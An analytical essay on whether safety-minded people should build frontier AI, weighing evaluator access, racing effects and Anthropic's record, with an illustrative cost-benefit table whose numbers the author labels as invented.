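The premise that builders set the safety norms is too strong, since outside bodies find risks and write rules without building AI. Defenders of the "someone must build" argument can instead claim that these bodies need something from builders to succeed. The revised argument works if what builders supply would be scarce without careful builders, and if building is a better way to supply it than the alternatives.

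### If outside bodies need only that frontier models exist

The argument's first premise is that frontier AI is coming regardless. If that is true, evaluators will have models to test. Another builder gives them one more, but they would have plenty to do without it.

Karpf rejects that premise, but this does not help the defenders either. He holds that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that regulation shapes what companies find worth doing. Suppose he is right, and nobody would build frontier AI if careful people refused to. Their refusal would leave evaluators with nothing to test, but it would also leave no frontier models for the evaluators' norms to make safer. The evaluators' need for models to test would therefore not justify building them.

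A defender might reply that a careful lab gives outsiders earlier access, and so more time to prepare. Suppose a careful lab's model develops a dangerous ability in January and its rivals' models develop it in September. If outsiders can study the ability from January, they have eight months to design tests and warn people before the rivals release anything. The UK institute's early warning about Claude Mythos was a real example.

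This works only if the lab is ahead and gives outsiders access to its model. A lab that reached the same capability in October would save outsiders no time. If it did so in January but kept the model to itself, outsiders would learn nothing until September. It could sell the model to everyone in January, but then attackers would have it as early as the evaluators. To use the eight months safely, outsiders need the model before the public gets it, so they need the lab's cooperation. They need the leading lab to be a careful one only if another company in its place would have refused them access.

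The careful lab's lead may also speed up its rivals, because they watch what it does. Without the careful lab, they might have reached the same ability the following January instead of in September. In that case, the lead would have given outsiders eight months with the dangerous model but exposed the public to careless versions of it four months sooner.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much people can learn from weaker models. In his September essay, Amodei argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn too little about dangerous agents from the models they had then. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If so, time with capable models is more useful than time with weak ones, which favours early access. But it also makes speeding up the race more harmful now,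 because researchers can already learn a great deal from today's models.

### If outside bodies need some developer to cooperate

Even if the premise that frontier AI is coming is true, the companies that build it could refuse to cooperate with outside safety bodies. An evaluator that needs unreleased models or internal records may have to go without them. A careful new developer could supply them, but so could existing developers if customers, public pressure or the law gave them a reason.

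A new developer can give evaluators access only to its own systems. If five companies keep evaluators out and a sixth lets them in, the evaluators can examine only the sixth, which is probably not the most worrying one. A law could require all six to give access. But a new developer can act without waiting for a legislature, which matters in the United States, where compulsory access has barely begun. The need for cooperation is therefore a reason to start a new developer only to the extent that the other ways of getting cooperation are slow or likely to fail.

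Amodei has conceded much of this. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, he predicted that competition would make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on the risks of AI acting by itself, and wrote that "the only solution is legislation". He can still argue that a careful lab makes such a law more likely by showing that it is practical. But the claim that lawmakers depend on a safety-motivated lab's example is a different one, and it needs its own evidence.

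Careful people can also make a developer more cooperative by joining it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy Going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) why he took a job at Anthropic. He considered the objection that people who want to restrain AI development should work outside the companies, which have strong incentives to resist restraint. He replied that developers are well placed to promote restraint, for example by demonstrating good ways to evaluate danger, sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting appropriate regulation. He also knew safety-focused people at institutions he thought much more likely than Anthropic to do net harm, and their work there still seemed good to him. If he is right, careful people can be "among those who build" without founding another company.

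Founding a careful lab takes less money away from other safety work than it appears to, because investors who put billions into a lab for profit would not otherwise have given that money to METR. People are the scarcer resource, and an engineer who joins the lab is not available to write a regulator's tests. Carlsmith took seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, and urged safety-focused people to think hard about whether they would be more useful at a nonprofit, a government or another company.

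### If outside bodies need a safety-motivated lab

Only this kind of dependence supports the argument. If outside bodies need a safety-motivated lab, careful people who stayed away from the frontier would deprive them of something that no other developer would supply. To conclude that careful people should build, though, a defender has to establish five things:

- Other developers would not have done the same in the lab's place.
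- The lab has to be at the frontier, and slightly behind is not good enough.
- The careful labs that already exist are not enough.
- The lab stays careful.
- The good it does exceeds the harm of speeding up the race.

The first is part of what it means to depend on a safety-motivated lab, but defenders often assume it without showing it.

### Whether others would have done the same

Amodei stated directly in his November essay that a company that behaved as Anthropic intended could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. Carlsmith agrees. He thinks frontier developers are unusually well placed to do certain valuable things, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He feels worse when he imagines the industry without Anthropic than with it. He had already accepted a job there when he wrote this, but he also criticised the company at length in the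 same post, so he was not simply promoting his new employer.

Karpf's view of technology suggests a different answer. He thinks new technologies develop wherever the money is, and that regulation can change where the money goes. If so, a company's behaviour depends more on the rules and markets it faces than on its founders' character, and another company in Anthropic's position would have acted much the same way.

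Carlsmith's comparison is also hard to make because the other companies would have been different without Anthropic. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful, or they might have persuaded no one. The evidence from actual norms is mixed. Anthropic probably hastened the spread of scaling policies and gives METR better access than its rivals do, but OpenAI promised embedded evaluators on the same day as Anthropic.

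### Whether the lab has to lead

Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *The Checklist* that the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology. It could lose that access by running short of computing power, botching a major training run or missing an important change in methods. Bowman was writing about research, but setting norms can require the same access. A lab whose models don't pose a new danger cannot show others how to guard against it. Amodei adds that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards.

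However, Amodei concedes in a footnote that this pull still works to some extent when a company is not in the lead. Zvi used this against him, arguing that a company able to improve the industry's practices from second place or a shared first place has less of an excuse for racing ahead. They disagree about how much influence a lab loses by holding back a little and how much less it speeds up the field, but neither has estimated either amount.

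Anthropic may once have planned to stay near the front of AI development, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, where it would intensify the race. This is hearsay from a commenter in the forum discussion of Anthropic's 2023 essay, who recalled an employee describing the plan but doubted that it fitted the company's releases.

Another commenter thought that developers should pause building larger models and work out how new abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Someone who returned to the discussion in 2026 called this a sad missed opportunity, because the differences between successive models had become too vague to study this way. If that is true, at least one useful piece of safety work required a lab willing to delay building larger models.

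### Whether one careful lab is enough

Outside bodies that get their best access at a single lab could lose it if that lab fails or changes its mind. Carlsmith makes a similar point about staff, arguing that concentrating safety-focused people at Anthropic leaves the field overexposed to a single point of failure. A second careful lab would spread the risk, but the alternatives he mentions include nonprofits and governments, which can employ such people without adding a competitor.

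Two careful labs may also race each other. The commenter who recalled the employee's remark complained that OpenAI and Anthropic, which both presented themselves as safety-minded, were speeding up AI through their rivalry. A second lab also adds little to a norm that spreads by example, because once Anthropic has shown that a company can host embedded evaluators and stay in business, another lab that did so would mostly show the same thing again. A second lab would be more useful for a norm that several companies have to adopt together, such as an agreed slowdown, or if Anthropic went back on its terms.

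This premise is the most sensitive to timing. Someone who thought in 2021 that no AI developer was careful enough had a better reason to found a new one than someone in late 2026 who thinks Anthropic is careful enough.

### Whether the lab stays careful

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. Parekh (2026) described two recent examples in the newsletter article *AI*. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

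Parekh also cited Reuters' observation that 14 days is far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. The difference fits Amodei's view that companies need to slow down together, but it also suggests how much caution Anthropic will exercise alone. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Investors evidently did not mind, although a 14-day wait costs little and share prices move for many reasons.

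Decisions that cost the company more money would test it harder. In a comment under his own post, Carlsmith acknowledged that employees with shares lose money when the company puts safety ahead of sales, and could lose a lot if it left the race. The problem is worst among the leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. Carlsmith decided to accept shares for now and keep reconsidering. Zvi thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes does not, which fits its decision in February 2026 to loosen its pledge to delay dangerous development.

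In an interview quoted under Carlsmith's post, Holden Karnofsky said he personally would want no part in developing an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, since other companies and governments might take the warning seriously or might dismiss it and carry on. This is a sensible way to decide, but an outside body can't plan around it, because the decision depends on a political judgement that the company would make at the time.

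### Whether the gain exceeds the harm

Amodei accepts that leading the field also accelerates it. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic's good actions outweigh its contribution to the race and to risky development, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He defends Anthropic only on the grounds that things would be worse without it.

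Zvi disagrees even about that. He argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence so that it can also lead on safety, and that this pushes its rivals to do both. He believes that even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate, so getting other companies to copy them does little to make up for speeding those companies up. He and Amodei could agree on how far the practices spread and still disagree about whether to build, because they disagree about how much good the practices do.

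The value of a norm also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If safety is easy, good norms add little, but speeding up AI development does little harm. If safety is nearly impossible, norms will not be enough, and every lost month matters. The case for a careful lab is strongest between these extremes. In the 2023 discussion, a member of Anthropic's staff said that the company's views averaged out to something like an even spread across the possible levels of difficulty. One critic replied that this spread let Anthropic justify building larger models against any objection, since it could always appeal to a different level.

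How much a lab accelerates the field depends partly on what it does with its models. Another commenter ranked the options from least to most harmful: build nothing, build a model in complete secrecy, build one that competitors find out about, show it off to the public, and release it. The commenter credited Anthropic with not releasing Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Someone else replied that OpenAI's staff had heard about Claude anyway, and guessed, with about 30% confidence, that this was a substantial reason OpenAI developed ChatGPT. Nobody confirmed the story, but a lab could plausibly speed up its rivals without releasing anything, because knowing that something is possible makes it easier to build.

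### A worked example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. They show how the premises interact but provide no evidence about the real risks.

Suppose frontier AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which falls to 8% if every developer admits embedded evaluators. The norm is therefore worth 2 percentage points. With a careful lab in the lead, there is a 60% chance that developers adopt the norm. Without the lab the chance is 30%, because customers, governments or another developer might bring the norm about. The lab also speeds up the whole field by four months, and each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 points to the risk. The lab's net benefit is

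(p₁ − p₀) × r − m × c

where p₁ and p₀ are the chances of the norm with and without the lab, r is the reduction in risk from the norm, m is the number of months lost and c is the cost of each month. That gives (0.6 − 0.3) × 2 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.2 points, so the lab is just worth having. A defender who credited it with the norm's full 60% chance would put the gain at 1.2 points, three times the cost. But half of that gain would have come without the lab.

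Each of the other rows below changes one part of the story. Gains, costs and net benefits are in percentage points of risk.

| Case | Chance of the norm with this effort | Chance without it | Gain | Cost of lost time | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful lab leads | 60% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| Others are more likely to act anyway | 60% | 45% | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| The lab stays slightly behind and costs only one month | 50% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.10 | +0.30 |
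| A second careful lab joins the first and costs two more months | 65% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| The lab has a 30% chance of ceasing to be careful | 51% | 30% | 0.42 | 0.40 | +0.02 |
| The norm reduces risk by only half a point | 60% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| Each lost month costs 0.25 points | 60% | 30% | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| The same people work for evaluators and lawmakers | 42% | 30% | 0.24 | 0.00 | +0.24 |

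In the original case, the lab does net harm if the norm had more than a 40% chance of coming about without it, and at exactly 40% the lab's benefit and harm cancel out. Critics therefore do not have to show that the norm was certain to come about without the lab.

The lab that stays slightly behind does better than the leader here because it makes the field lose much less time, even though it has less influence. The leader would do better if the difference in speed were smaller or the difference in influence were larger.

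If a careful lab loses interest in safety, it no longer makes the norm more likely but still speeds up the field. In the table, a 30% chance of this lowers the average chance of the norm to 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%, which removes nearly all the benefit.

The row with the higher value per month follows from Amodei's view of time. If an extra year would reduce the risk by 3 points, each month is worth 0.25 points, and the lab is worthwhile only if it speeds up the field by less than 2.4 months. A defender who values time this highly has to argue that the lab's effect on the race is small, or that most of it came in earlier years, when a month was worth less.

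The last row compares the lab with another use of the same people. Founding a lab can be better than doing nothing without being the best choice.

The example counts only norms. A fuller calculation would also include the chance that the lab's own models cause the catastrophe, and the lab's safety research, which could be worth more than everything in the table.

### From "someone must build" to "we must build"

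Even if all five premises are true, they show only that there should be a careful lab at the frontier, not who should run it. If a village needs a doctor, it doesn't follow that I should start treating patients. That depends on whether the village already has a doctor and whether I would be any good. The phrase "careful people" makes this gap easy to miss, because almost anyone who considers founding a lab for safety will count themselves as careful.

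One of the commenters on Anthropic's 2023 essay pointed out a further problem. Different groups will make different errors in estimating how hard it is to make AI safe, and those whose errors make them too optimistic will be the most willing to build. Suppose that founding another lab would really increase the risk by 0.1 points. Ten groups honestly estimate the effect, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Each group then has a 31% chance of wrongly concluding that its lab would help. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one group makes this mistake is

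1 − 0.69¹⁰ ≈ 98%

One lab is enough to speed up the race, so the result depends on the most optimistic group, however sensible the others are. The groups read the same essays and talk to each other, so their errors are partly shared, and the chance that at least one group is too optimistic is lower than if they judged independently. But a group that is unusually keen to build should still suspect its own estimate and ask whether informed people with nothing to gain agree with it.

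The word "we" can also refer to a whole country or group of countries. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". That could happen if every developer in the democratic world stopped. If only Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would carry on, and Chinese developers would still have to catch up with them. His point is a reason for democracies to have frontier developers, but it leaves open whether Anthropic should be one of them.

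Karpf objects to letting the industry, and particularly Amodei, decide such questions. Carlsmith, although he went to work for Anthropic, thinks no private company should be able to impose this much risk on everyone. A public licensing body could decide who was careful enough to build AI, so the decision would not depend on the developers' opinions of themselves.

The argument "we must build" also requires a different justification depending on who makes it. Founders have to justify adding a competitor, while an existing company has to justify staying in the race. Amodei says that Anthropic's record validates its strategy, but past successes count only as evidence of what the company will do next. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out and turn to advocacy or openly published safety research.

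An employee has less to justify than a founder. Carlsmith believes that Anthropic does more good than harm, but says that his decision to join did not depend on this, as long as his own work there would do good. He could be right even if nobody should have founded the company.
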